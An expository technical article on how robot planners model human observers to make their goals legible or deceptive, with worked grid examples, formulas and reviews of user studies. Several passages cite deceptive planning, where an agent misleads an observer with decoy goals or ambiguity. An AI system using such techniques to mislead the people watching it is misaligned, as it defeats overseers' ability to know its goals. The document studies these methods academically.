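# Observer models in legible and deceptive planning, and what happens when they are wrong

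## What a planner assumes about the one who watches

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds efficient sequences of actions for reaching a goal. Most planning problems do not include an observer. In observer-aware planning, a person or program watches an agent and tries to infer which of several candidate goals it is pursuing, a task called goal recognition. The agent might be a robot arm with two bottles in front of it, or a delivery drone with several possible addresses. The planner chooses actions partly for their effect on the observer's inference.

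Legible behaviour lets an observer infer the true goal early and confidently. Deceptive behaviour keeps the observer from believing in the true goal, either by suggesting a false one (a decoy goal) or by staying ambiguous. Predictable behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain the difference between legible and predictable behaviour with handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly for others, but in a diary they use their usual scrawl, which is what a friend who opened the diary would expect to find. A robot hand that reaches straight for the right-hand one of two neighbouring bottles is predictable, but for much of the way the observer has little evidence of which bottle it will reach. Swinging out to the right first is more legible because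 it shows the goal sooner.

To choose such actions, the planner needs an observer model, which is an assumption about what the observer sees, expects and concludes. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, regard such models as a minimum requirement for systems that work with people, and point out that the same models can be used to obfuscate and lie. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, explain that a legible robot is meant to make the observer think its goal is G, so the planner has to judge its plans by what the observer believes about the robot, which may be inaccurate. Inaccurate beliefs need not do much harm if the planner allows for them, but problems arise when the planner is wrong about the observer. This difference between the observer model and the way the real observer reasons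 is called misspecification.

### From efficiency to belief

Nearly all of these planners use some version of one observer model. It is based on the principle of rational action, the expectation that an agent will pursue its goal more or less efficiently. Developmental psychologists had found this expectation in infants between six and twelve months old, who apply it even to shapes moving on a screen. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned it into a computation. They used a planner to calculate how probable the observed actions would be under each goal, then applied Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. Dragan and Srinivasa applied the same idea to robot motion.

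Some notation makes the steps easier to follow. The agent starts at $S$ and has reached $Q$ by a path $\xi$ of cost $C(\xi)$. Write $V_G(q)$ for the cost of the cheapest path from a position $q$ to the goal $G$. An observer who believed in perfect efficiency would give probability zero to every path except the cheapest, which is too strict, since nobody is astonished by a path that is slightly off. So the model lets the probability of a complete route fall exponentially with its cost:

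$$P(\text{route} \mid G) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\text{cost of route}}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the Boltzmann assumption, named after a distribution in statistical physics in which $\alpha$ would be a temperature. Here $\alpha$ is called the efficiency parameter, although it measures how much inefficiency the observer expects. With $\alpha = 1$, a route that costs one unit more is about 2.7 times less probable. With $\alpha = 4$, it is only about 1.3 times less probable.

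The observer has seen only the beginning of a route. The probability of that beginning, given $G$, is the share of all routes from $S$ to $G$ that start with it, each route weighted by its probability. That means summing over every way of finishing the journey and dividing by a sum over every way of making it, which is usually too much work. Dragan and Srinivasa replace each sum by a term for its cheapest route alone. The result is

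$$P(\xi \mid G) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{C(\xi) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The numerator of the fraction is the excess cost of $G$: the cost of reaching $G$ through the observed path minus the cost of the cheapest path to it. Write it $\Delta_G$. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior $P(G)$, the observer's belief before the agent has moved:

$$P(G \mid \xi) = \frac{P(G)\, e^{-\Delta_G/\alpha}}{\sum_{G'} P(G')\, e^{-\Delta_{G'}/\alpha}}$$

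### The cost already spent cancels

Look at what differs between goals in that last formula. The cost spent so far, $C(\xi)$, sits in every $\Delta_G$ and is the same number each time, because the agent has walked only one path. So the factor $e^{-C(\xi)/\alpha}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it drops out:

$$P(G \mid S, Q) \propto P(G)\, \exp\left(\frac{V_G(S) - V_G(Q)}{\alpha}\right)$$

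The observer's belief depends only on how much nearer the agent has come to each goal since it started, not on the path it took.

Masters and Sardina (2019) proved a version of this for path planning in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, and found it counter-intuitive. In their example, an airport surveillance system could follow a passenger from the entrance through the newsagent, the bathroom and the coffee stand, constantly recalculating the likely boarding gate. Under this model, the system could rank the gates in the same order using only the entrance and the passenger's current position. It could even compute the beliefs for every spot in the building before anybody arrives and store them as a map.

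The proof needs three conditions. Each observation must give the agent's complete state, which on a map is its location. The observer must know where the agent started. The steps of the path must also have happened in the order the observer saw them, whereas in task planning steps can sometimes be reversed or run at the same time. Masters and Sardina started from an older recognition formula that uses an S-shaped curve instead of a plain exponential, and for that formula only the ranking of the goals stays the same. They later noted in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (2019) that with the plain exponential the probabilities themselves agree.

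Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, arrive at the same dependence on start and current position for agents whose moves can go astray, as long as the randomness has little effect on behaviour. (Their printed formula lacks the division by $\alpha$. It belongs there, since their $V$ is in units of cost.)

Because the agent's history cancels out of the plain exponential model, returning to the same cell doesn't change the model's estimate. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, an agent on a grid with three goals sets off on an efficient path towards one of them, then walks in loops through the same cell. A human watcher would presumably start to wonder whether that was still the goal, but the model gives it a probability of 0.98 both when the agent first reaches the cell and after ten visits. The older S-shaped formula does worse,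 because the probability it gives that goal rises slightly with every loop. On a zigzag path, that formula swings from 0.98 for one goal to more than 0.99 for another within a few steps. Masters and Sardina fix this by letting the expected inefficiency grow as the path becomes wasteful for every goal, which makes the estimate depend on the agent's history again. The probability of the favoured goal then falls from 0.98 to 0.34 over the ten visits, about where it would be with no evidence.

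### Two goals on a grid

Suppose an agent on a grid can step left, right, up or down, and each step costs 1. It starts at (0,0). Goal A is at (−5,5) and goal B is at (5,5), so each is ten steps away. The observer initially thinks the two goals are equally likely. After two steps, the agent is at (−1,1).

From there A is eight steps off. Two steps spent plus eight to go makes ten, the same as the cheapest path, so the excess cost of A is 0. B is still ten steps off, which makes twelve in all and an excess cost of 2. Belief in A is therefore

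$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2/\alpha}}$$

or 0.88 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.62 when $\alpha = 4$. The agent has done the same thing in both cases. An observer who expects sloppiness just reads less into it.

The agent could also reach (−1,1) by a longer route: right, up, left, left. After these four steps, the excess costs are 2 for A and 4 for B. The difference is still 2, so belief in A is again 0.88 or 0.62, even though the first step went towards B.

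On this grid, upward steps carry no information because they bring both goals closer by the same amount. In the columns between the two goals, the observer's belief therefore depends only on the agent's column. Belief in the left goal reaches 0.88 when the agent is one column left of the start if $\alpha = 1$, and four columns left if $\alpha = 4$.

These figures use the cheapest-route shortcut, which is fairly crude on a grid because so many routes tie for shortest. There are 252 shortest routes from the start to each goal. From (−1,1) there are 70 to A and 210 to B. At $\alpha = 1$, counting all the shortest routes instead of just one lowers belief in A from 0.88 to about 0.71. Including longer routes would change it again, but on an open grid there are so many that the full sum does not converge at this value of $\alpha$. Savas and colleagues, who do not use the shortcut, keep their sum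 finite by discounting later steps. Two planners can therefore both assume a Boltzmann observer with $\alpha = 1$ and predict noticeably different beliefs from the same walk.

### What the planner has to fix

Before the formula yields a number, somebody has to settle eight things.

- The goal set. Planner and observer share one short list, here A and B, and the observer never looks beyond it. A watcher who begins to suspect that the robot has broken down has no place in the formula, which is why Dragan and Srinivasa bound how far a legible motion may stray from the expected one.
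- The priors. For a first meeting they are usually equal. After several meetings, Savas and colleagues suggest, one could build them from the agent's record.
- The cost function, meaning what counts as efficient in the observer's eyes. Distance is the common choice. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Trajectory Optimization for Predictable and Legible Motion*, leave finding the right function for a particular user as future work.
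- The efficiency parameter $\alpha$. Savas and colleagues assume that the agent knows it, though they say one could absorb it into the cost function and learn both from demonstrations. Masters and Sardina use a rate $\beta$ that runs the other way, so that a small $\beta$ goes with a lot of expected inefficiency.
- What the observer sees. In the standard case that is every step. With a partial view, even absence counts as evidence: in an example from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), belief in one goal drops because the agent fails to turn up in a cell where it would have been visible.
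- Memory. The standard observer retains the start perfectly and for ever, and needs nothing else besides the current position.
- Whether inference is online or offline.
- Whether the observer thinks that the agent is acting for an audience.

Online inference means updating a belief at every step of the behaviour. In offline inference, the observer judges from a complete record, and the recogniser gets all the observations at once, as *Goal Mirroring in Humans and Agents* describes it. Under the formula above, the last online belief equals the offline judgment on the same observations. The choice matters much more to a planner, because legible motion is meant to inform the observer early. The usual legibility score gives early beliefs extra weight, so it assumes an observer who forms beliefs during the motion.

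People do not treat the two tasks alike, and they do not have the standard observer's memory either. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, pausing each partway so that the viewers could rate how likely each goal was. The ratings correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the agent keeps one goal throughout, at 0.97 with a model in which the agent can change its goal, and at 0.96 with a crude rule based only on the latest step. In one case, the dot went round a wall instead of through a gap leading straight to B, which was evidence against B, and then took a clear step towards B. The viewers switched to favouring B at that point, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

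The dot left a trace of its whole path on the screen, so the viewers didn't need to remember it, but they still gave the old evidence less weight.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the path up to its last pause and then said which goal the agent had been pursuing at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model fell to 0.57, against 0.95 for the model with changing goals. Some of that gap comes from the question, which suggests that the agent may have changed its mind, whereas a fixed-goal model has to give the same answer for every point on a path. The first experiment is better evidence against the standard observer. Its margin looks modest because all the models predicted much the same ratings on most trials. They differed when the agent's early moves suggested one goal and its later moves another, a pattern that a deceptive planner produces on purpose.

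The last item on the list is the audience. Masters and Sardina distinguish keyhole recognition, where the agent behaves as though nobody were watching, from intended recognition, where it tries to reveal its goal, and deceptive recognition, where it tries to mislead. The standard formula is for keyhole recognition, so it describes an observer who takes each move as a step towards some goal and never as a message. Yet the planner uses that formula to choose which messages to send, and the resulting plans can depart from the efficient behaviour the observer supposedly expects. An observer who noticed this would have good reason to stop using the formula.

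The model also assumes that the observer neither intervenes nor learns. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, keep the same posterior over goals but criticise earlier deceptive path planners for assuming a passive observer, and they let their own observer block parts of the map or change the cost of crossing them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) still uses a simplified, static observer, but acknowledges that a real one, human or machine, would revise its predictions after seeing more examples and might learn to recognise a deceptive motion that the agent repeats.

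### Shortfall and regret

When an observer model is wrong, there are two quite different ways to count the damage. Let $U(\pi, o)$ be the result of a plan $\pi$ with an observer $o$, scored so that higher is better. For a legible planner it could be belief in the true goal after the first step; for a deceptive one, one minus that belief. Call the assumed observer $m$ and the real one $r$, and let $\pi_m$ be the plan that the planner picks because it does best with $m$. Then

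$$\text{shortfall} = U(\pi_m, m) - U(\pi_m, r)$$

$$\text{regret} = \max_{\pi} U(\pi, r) - U(\pi_m, r)$$

Shortfall is the result the plan would get with the assumed observer minus the result it gets with the real one. Regret is the best result attainable with the real observer minus the result the plan gets. Shortfall, unlike regret, can be negative if the real observer is easier to inform or fool than the planner assumed.

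The grid shows that a plan can have a shortfall in belief without any regret. Suppose the agent's goal is A, it wants the observer to know this as early as possible, and the planner assumes $\alpha = 1$. The best first step is then to the left, and the planner predicts that the observer's belief in A will reach 0.88. If the real observer has $\alpha = 4$, belief reaches only 0.62, a shortfall of 0.26. But stepping left is also the best first step for an observer with $\alpha = 4$, and it remains the best step until the agent reaches A's column. The planner's regret is therefore zero, even though it was wrong about the observer.

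The planner can also make the opposite mistake and assume an observer who expects the agent to wander at random, with $\alpha$ so large that no step changes the observer's belief. The planner then predicts a belief of 0.5 in A after any first step, so it has no reason to prefer one, and it happens to send the agent up. The real observer has $\alpha = 1$. After one step up, that observer's belief in A is 0.5, as predicted, so the shortfall is zero. A step left would have brought the belief to 0.88. The regret is therefore 0.38, but the planner could not detect it from the outcome.

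Whether a wrong observer model leads to regret depends on what $U$ includes. Savas and colleagues point out that an observer with an extremely large $\alpha$ cannot be misled, because its belief stays where it began whatever the agent does. A deceptive planner that assumed a small $\alpha$ and sent its agent on a long detour past a decoy would have a shortfall. If $U$ counts only belief, there is no regret, since no other route would have fooled that observer either. There is regret if $U$ also counts path length, because the detour made the path longer without misleading the observer.

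Shortfall is also easier to measure than regret. Researchers only need to test one plan on real observers and compare the outcome with the prediction. Regret depends on the best possible plan for those observers, which is rarely known. An experiment that compares a plan with a few alternatives can therefore give only a lower bound on regret, equal to the margin by which the best alternative outperformed the plan.

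## A robot arm that exaggerates its reach

To make a robot's goal legible, the planner in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) calculates how far the robot's hand should swing to one side as it reaches for one of two bottles. The planner uses the Boltzmann observer with $\alpha$ fixed at 1. Dragan and Srinivasa showed the resulting motions to several hundred people, and some were so exaggerated that the model no longer described how the people reasoned.

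### Scoring a whole motion

Belief in the true goal changes as a motion unfolds, so a planner that compares motions has to boil many beliefs down to one number. Dragan and Srinivasa use a weighted average:

$$L(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

Here $G^*$ is the true goal, $T$ is the duration of the motion, and $\xi_{S \to \xi(t)}$ is the part of the motion the observer has seen by time $t$. The weight $f$ falls steadily to zero, so the score depends heavily on the observer's early beliefs and hardly at all on those formed as the hand closes on the bottle. The score runs from 0 to 1.

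On the grid with goals A and B, suppose one agent walks five steps left and then five up to A, while another walks five up and then five left. Both take the minimum of ten steps. With $\alpha = 1$ and weights that fall from 9 after the first step to 0 after the last, the left-first path scores 0.97 and the up-first path scores 0.60. The up-first path scores lower because the observer's probability for A stays at 0.5 during the first five steps, which carry most of the weight.

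Legibility is free on that grid because so many shortest routes tie. A robot's hand has only one cheapest route under the cost that Dragan and Srinivasa assume:

$$C[\xi] = \frac{1}{2}\int \lVert \xi'(t) \rVert^2\, dt$$

The planner scores each motion by adding up the squared speed along the way. A straight line at constant speed has the lowest score, and the paper takes this to be the motion people expect. Any swing to the side raises the score, so the planner usually has to give up some predictability to gain legibility.

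### Climbing the score

To find a legible motion, the planner uses gradient ascent. It stores the motion as a list of waypoints and starts from the straight line. For every waypoint it computes the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest, moves the waypoints accordingly, and repeats:

$$\xi_{i+1} = \xi_i + \frac{1}{\eta} M^{-1} \nabla L(\xi_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ holds those directions, $\eta$ controls the size of the step (a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step), and the matrix $M$ spreads each shift over the neighbouring waypoints to keep the path smooth. After some rounds, the path bulges away from the wrong bottle. Exaggeration is a standard principle of animation, but here it came out of the optimisation. As Dragan and Srinivasa remarked in 2014, nobody had programmed it into the robot.

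How much the path bulges depends on the scene. The robot needs to exaggerate more when the bottles stand close together. If there are three in a row and the robot is reaching for the middle one, a straight path is best, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring bottle. The planner may also move the hand closer to an obstacle than anyone would expect, because moving to that side makes the goal clearer. The planner may not find the best motion, since gradient ascent only goes uphill from where it starts. Dragan and Srinivasa found that different starting paths could end in different motions.

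### Why the bulge keeps growing

Left to run, the optimiser does something odd: it makes the path wider and wider. A little algebra explains why. If every trip gets the same unit of time, the cheapest cost from a position $q$ to a goal $G$ is half the squared distance, $V_G(q) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert G - q\rVert^2$. Put this into the Boltzmann observer's formula for two equally likely goals, the right one $G_R$ and the other one $G_O$, and most of the terms cancel. What remains is

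$$\log \frac{P(G_R \mid q)}{P(G_O \mid q)} = (G_R - G_O) \cdot (q - S)$$

The right-hand side is the distance the hand has moved sideways, away from the wrong bottle, multiplied by the distance between the bottles. If the gap between the bottles is halved, the hand has to move twice as far to produce the same belief, which is why crowded scenes need more exaggeration. The product has no upper limit, so a hand that has already gone far past the correct bottle can always raise the observer's belief a little by going further.

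Dragan and Srinivasa prove the same result from the gradient. In a scene with two goals and this cost, the gradient points away from the other goal at every waypoint. It vanishes only at infinity, where the path's cost is also infinite. The gains shrink as belief approaches 1, but they never reach zero.

The cost of the path so far cancels out of the belief, so the detour does not count against the true goal. Moving the hand two metres off to the right is a very inefficient way to reach the right-hand bottle, but it is an even less efficient way to reach the left-hand one, and the model only compares the two.

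A person could decide that the robot wants neither. Dragan and Srinivasa did not add that conclusion to the observer model, but limited the cost of the path instead:

$$C[\xi] \le \beta$$

They call the set of paths that satisfy this limit a trust region because they think the model can be trusted for those paths. While the path's cost is below $\beta$, the planner climbs as before. Once the cost reaches $\beta$, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise the cost, and makes a small correction if the path has drifted over the limit. The smallest possible $\beta$ allows only the straight line, while a very large one allows nearly any path, and the odd behaviour returns.

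The theory does not supply a value for $\beta$, so researchers have to show people motions with different limits and see where more exaggeration stops helping.

### Seven limits and three hundred viewers

For the main study, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 320 people online and analysed the answers of 297, after dropping incomplete data and anyone who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped the video as soon as they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The videos differed only in the limit on path cost. One showed a straight line, which the paper labels $\beta = 0$ for convenience, and the others showed optimised paths for $\beta$ = 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to rise with $\beta$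 and then fall.

The scores rose with the limit $\beta$ at first, and the best mean came at $\beta = 40$. The limit had a significant effect overall (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < 0.001) and accounted for about a fifth of the variance. Every path with $\beta$ of 20 or more scored significantly better than the straight line. The scores did not fall significantly above 40, even at 320, so by this measure alone the extra exaggeration neither helped nor hurt.

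The timing of the answers suggested a reason. With the widest path, nearly everyone guessed either almost at once or at the very end. A quick correct guess earned a high score whatever the dot did afterwards, so the score could not reflect any later confusion.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore ran a follow-up with 90 people and chose the stopping point themselves. They showed the first half of the motion for $\beta$ = 0, 40 or 320, then asked viewers which goal the dot was heading for, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7, and how strongly they believed it was heading for neither goal. Confidence, with confident wrong answers counted as negative, was higher at 40 than at either extreme, and the overall test for a difference between the three groups gave p = 0.03. For a post hoc comparison involving the 40 group, the paper reports p = 0.45 with a t statistic of 2.43, but a t of that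 size with 57 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.02. It is therefore safer to rely on the overall test, which shows that the groups differed but not which pairs did. The evidence is much stronger for the "neither goal" question, where people who saw the widest path ($\beta$ = 320) believed this far more strongly than people who saw the path for $\beta$ = 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < 0.001).

The predicted decline appeared only in the second measure, which Dragan and Srinivasa chose after the first had failed to show it. The choice was reasonable, given what the first measure could not detect. Still, the evidence for a decline comes only from 90 people watching a dot in a single scene.

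A planner that goes by its own score should prefer the path for 320 to the path for 40, because a looser limit gives it more paths to choose from. Viewers showed no sign of the improvement predicted by the score, which is a shortfall. Whether there was also regret depends on the measure. The path for 320 was not significantly worse in the stopping task, but it did worse on confidence in the follow-up, where the margin is a lower bound on the regret. If path cost also counts, the path for 320 is the worse choice in both studies, because its cost limit is eight times as high and viewers showed no benefit.

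### Adding "neither goal" to the grid

We can crudely add the viewers' third option, "neither goal", to the grid. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Dragan and Srinivasa. The observer initially considers A, B and "neither goal" equally likely, and $\alpha$ is still 1. Under A and B, the likelihood of a path is $e^{-\Delta}$ as before, where $\Delta$ is the excess cost. Under "neither goal", every path has likelihood $e^{-4}$.

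Now let the agent walk up one step and then keep going left, past A's column, which is five columns from the start.

| Position | Steps taken | Excess cost of A | Belief in A, two goals only | Belief in A with "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1,1) | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| (−5,1) | 6 | 0 | above 0.999 | 0.98 |
| (−7,1) | 8 | 4 | above 0.999 | 0.50 |
| (−9,1) | 10 | 8 | above 0.999 | about 0.02 |

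At (−1,1) the third hypothesis, "neither", hardly changes the observer's belief, because the path so far is efficient for A. By (−9,1) the agent has wasted eight steps if its goal is A and eighteen if its goal is B. With only those two hypotheses, the ten-step difference puts belief in A above 0.999. When "neither" is included, its likelihood of $e^{-4}$ is much higher than A's $e^{-8}$, and belief in A drops to about 0.02.

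The cost of the motion so far no longer cancels, because it lowers the likelihoods of A and B equally but doesn't change that of "neither". Wasted motion therefore makes both goals less probable. A planner that used this observer would stop exaggerating somewhere around A's column, without needing a separate $\beta$.

The fixed $e^{-4}$ is only a stand-in. A full model would need a probability distribution over the paths of an agent pursuing neither goal, and under any such distribution a particular ten-step path can be no more probable than any of its own beginnings. The likelihoods for A and B have a similar defect, because the lowest-cost-route shortcut gives every efficient beginning the value 1. This is harmless when comparing A with B, but not when comparing them with a different kind of hypothesis. It is also unclear how an agent pursuing neither bottle should move, since a broken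 robot might stop, twitch or continue smoothly in the wrong direction. Limiting the path's cost avoids having to specify that movement.

### The cost that people expect

Both the legibility score and the trust region depend on the planner's guess at the observer's cost function $C$. The guess was good for a dot on a screen. Dragan and Srinivasa's 2014 article reports an experiment with 432 people in which viewers drew the path they expected before seeing any motion. For the dot, they mostly drew a straight line.

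The same experiment included a person's arm and HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. Under the assumed cost, viewers should have found a direct reach by HERB more expected than one that swung out to the right, but they did not rate it as more expected. Some of them had drawn straight lines for HERB, and others had drawn something closer to the swing.

Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to come round from the right to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the right, but because the robot would be more cautious than a human. A third expected the robot to move one joint at a time, so that the hand would trace two straight lines joined at a corner. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to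 push against the other object as a prop. Five people are too few to show which expectation is common, but their answers cast doubt on using a single cost function for all observers.

HERB's swing to the right was still more legible than its direct reach. Across all three characters, the legible motions scored higher for quick, correct guesses (a mean of 6.75 against 5.73), although the effect was small. The advantage was clear for the dot and for HERB but weaker for the human arm, perhaps because viewers have firm ideas about how people move and lose confidence when they see small oddities. HERB's swing worked despite the wrong cost function because, with two objects side by side, almost any distance-based notion of efficiency makes a swing to the right better evidence for the right-hand object. The error in $C$ changes the strength of the evidence but not which object it favors, much as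 a wrong $\alpha$ on the grid left the best first step unchanged.

There is less reason to expect the same luck with a whole arm. The 2013 planner can optimise all seven joints of a robot arm at once, and Dragan and Srinivasa show an example in which the hand's path looks much like the paths that had worked before. They advise caution about this example because they did not know what people expect of such an arm. The assumed cost favours straight lines in the space of joint angles, which may not look straight or natural to an observer, especially on an arm that is not built like a human one.

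A wrong $C$ also makes the trust region less reliable. The region is meant to exclude motions that would surprise people, but it measures surprise by the assumed cost. If people expect something else, the limit may allow motions that baffle them and exclude others they would have found ordinary. The value 40 applies only to that scene and cost function, and in 2014 Dragan and Srinivasa still listed finding $\beta$ for a given situation as an open problem.

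One remedy is for the robot to learn what its observers expect, and another is for the observers to get used to the robot. Dragan's 2015 thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, explores both. Learning a cost function from a person's demonstrations works when there are few dimensions, but she judges it intractable for a full arm, where the planner can only adapt individual demonstrations to new situations. Familiarity helped people predict motions based on the squared-speed cost, but helped much less when the cost was less natural. In a study where people worked alongside a robot, predictable motion led to better teamwork than motion planned without considering an observer, and legible motion led to better teamwork still, though the second improvement was smaller than the first.

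### Later tests with people

Recent experiments give a mixed picture, partly because they ask more of the observer than to watch a dot.

The levelling-off at $\beta = 40$ has a close parallel in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study in which a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers the person's goal and helps. Liu and colleagues wanted the robot's help to reveal which goal it had inferred. Their legibility score, which is related to the 2013 one, compares the probability of a single movement under the inferred goal with its probability under the most easily confused alternative. Twenty people played a simulated version with two objects close together, which paused halfway so they could say which object they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with no weight on legibility, barely better than chance, 96% with a medium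 weight and 99% with a high weight. Ratings of the collaboration rose from 4.25 out of 10 with no weight to 7.00 with a medium weight, then levelled off at 6.95 with a high weight, and some participants found the strongest setting too assertive. Another 15 people used a real six-joint arm. Legible help cut their joystick effort by 27% but made the task take 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not pause the real arm to ask what people believed, so the evidence about beliefs comes from the simulation.

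Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the legibility score to a seven-joint arm in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. They optimised the path of the hand and used a standard planner for the joints. Sixty people each supervised the arm through 64 attempts to put a shape into a hole, and pushed it back on course when they thought it was going wrong. The robot's own plan would have succeeded in 75% of the attempts for some participants and 25% for the others. With both legible and predictable motions, people were more sensitive to flawed behaviour from the competent robot than from the incompetent one. They also withheld necessary corrections more often with the incompetent robot, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had predicted. The legibility score doesn't account for the robot's past performance, except perhaps in the priors, and doesn't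 model when a person will act on a belief.

A corridor experiment is a harder case for the standard approach. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people repeatedly pass a slow wheeled robot head-on in a corridor two metres wide. One of the five controllers made the robot's destination legible, with extra weight on early belief as in the 2013 score. It was rated lowest for competence, at 4.62 on a nine-point scale, though not significantly below a controller with no legibility term, at 5.05. People also moved most abruptly around it. Controllers that signalled which side the robot would pass on, and that adapted to the person's movements, scored 5.66 and 5.75.

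The observer model in that corridor had the wrong goals, the two ends of the hallway. A robot driving straight along the hallway already shows which end it is heading for, but the people coming the other way needed to know whether to step left or right. Goyal and colleagues also asked whether participants could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was heading, and found no significant difference between any of the controllers. Part of the benefit of signalling a side came from adapting to the person. When the robot picked its side at random and stuck to it, people moved more smoothly than with the destination controller but did not rate the robot significantly better.

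Other researchers still use formulas in place of observers. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a planner with adjustable legibility, tests it on simulated reaching, and leaves tests with people to future work. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues sensibly have the robot exaggerate only when another goal lies where it could cause confusion. They judge the results by path length and by how far the robot stays from the wrong goal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still measures legibility with the 2013 score, but uses path length instead of squared speed as the cost function, which changes the assumed observer considerably. When two goals are equally far from the start, the log-odds can never exceed the distance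 between the goals if the cost is path length, but they grow without limit if it is squared speed. This kind of score also cannot show whether people find the motion less legible than predicted, because it is calculated from the assumed observer.

Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested the score on motions from a different source. They made eight robot arm motions by hand and showed them to 640 people online, stopping each video at four points to ask for a guess. They then scored the same clips with ten legibility formulas from six papers. For most of the formulas, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, the rank correlation with the share of correct guesses had an absolute value of around 0.5. Some of that correlation may only reflect that the score and the share of correct guesses both tend to rise as more of the motion becomes visible.

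In a simulated scene that 102 people saw from one of three angles, Dragan and Srinivasa's score correlated negatively with how well viewers read the motions. There were only two motions to rank, so the negative correlation reflects a single wrong ranking, in which the straight motion scored higher but viewers on the whole read the other one better. How well they read either motion also depended on the viewing angle, which the score doesn't take into account.

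## Observers who see only part of the behaviour

The 2013 planner assumes an omniscient observer who knows exactly where the robot's hand is at every moment. But a swing to the right reveals the robot's goal only to someone who can see it. A person standing beside the robot has a flat view from one angle, perhaps with something in the way, and a sensor at a factory may register only that a package left. Several planners account for these limits by changing what the modelled observer sees, though most still assume that the observer reasons like the Boltzmann observer.

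### The path in the observer's picture

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, made a small change to the cost function. Their planner places an imaginary camera at the observer's eyes, projects each waypoint onto a flat image and measures the path's cost there:

$$\bar{C}(\xi) = C(T(\xi))$$

Here $T$ is the projection. The observer still expects a straight line at constant speed, but in the picture instead of the room. The log-odds for two equally likely bottles therefore keep their earlier form, with a bar over each letter to mark a position in the picture:

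$$\log \frac{P(G_R \mid q)}{P(G_O \mid q)} = (\bar{G}_R - \bar{G}_O) \cdot (\bar{q} - \bar{S})$$

Suppose a robot is reaching for the farther of two bottles, and the observer looks from the side, 9° above the horizontal, so that one bottle stands behind the other. If we ignore perspective, the picture shrinks distances along the line of sight to 0.16 of their length (the sine of 9°) but keeps 0.99 of any height. When the robot swings its hand 10 cm sideways, away from the near bottle, the hand moves only 1.6 cm in the picture. The gap between the bottles shrinks by the same factor, so this observer gets about a fortieth of the evidence from the swing that an omniscient observer would. Lifting the hand 10 cm moves it 9.9 cm up the picture. The far bottle also appears higher than the near one, so the observer gets about six times as much evidence from the lift as from the swing.

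The optimiser lifts the hand. At the same path cost, the lifted path is more legible from the side but, according to the model, less legible to an omniscient observer.

A second change handles obstacles that hide the robot. While the robot is in view, the observer reasons as before. Once it disappears, the observer knows where and how long ago it did so, and estimates its position with a hidden Markov model, a standard method for tracking something unseen. The observer's belief in a goal is then an average over the robot's possible positions. This belief can keep rising while the robot is hidden, but more slowly than if the robot were visible, because the observer has no reason to expect more exaggeration behind the obstacle. When the robot reappears, the cancellation from the standard formula applies, so the hidden stretch makes no difference to the belief.

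Exaggerating the motion behind an obstacle does not make it more legible. The gradient of the legibility score is zero at hidden waypoints, so the planner keeps the path nearly straight there, which leaves more of the permitted cost for the visible parts.

### Testing the wrong viewpoint on people

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested both models online, using paths of equal duration and cost. In the occlusion test, viewers looked down on a dot that travelled for 22 seconds and passed behind a grey area with a small window in it. The occlusion-aware path went through the window, while the path for an omniscient observer swung further to the right and missed it. Each viewer saw one of the two paths, and the video stopped after 6, 12 and 18 seconds for them to name the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A wrong answer scored zero, and earlier answers counted for more. Among 94 usable responses,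 the occlusion-aware path scored higher (t(92) = 2.65, p = 0.01).

The gap opened at the second stop and had almost closed by the third, when the dot was back in view. Nikolaidis and colleagues take this as evidence that hidden movements stop mattering once the robot reappears. The evidence is weak, because after 18 of the 22 seconds the dot was presumably close to its goal, and viewers would have agreed about the goal under almost any model.

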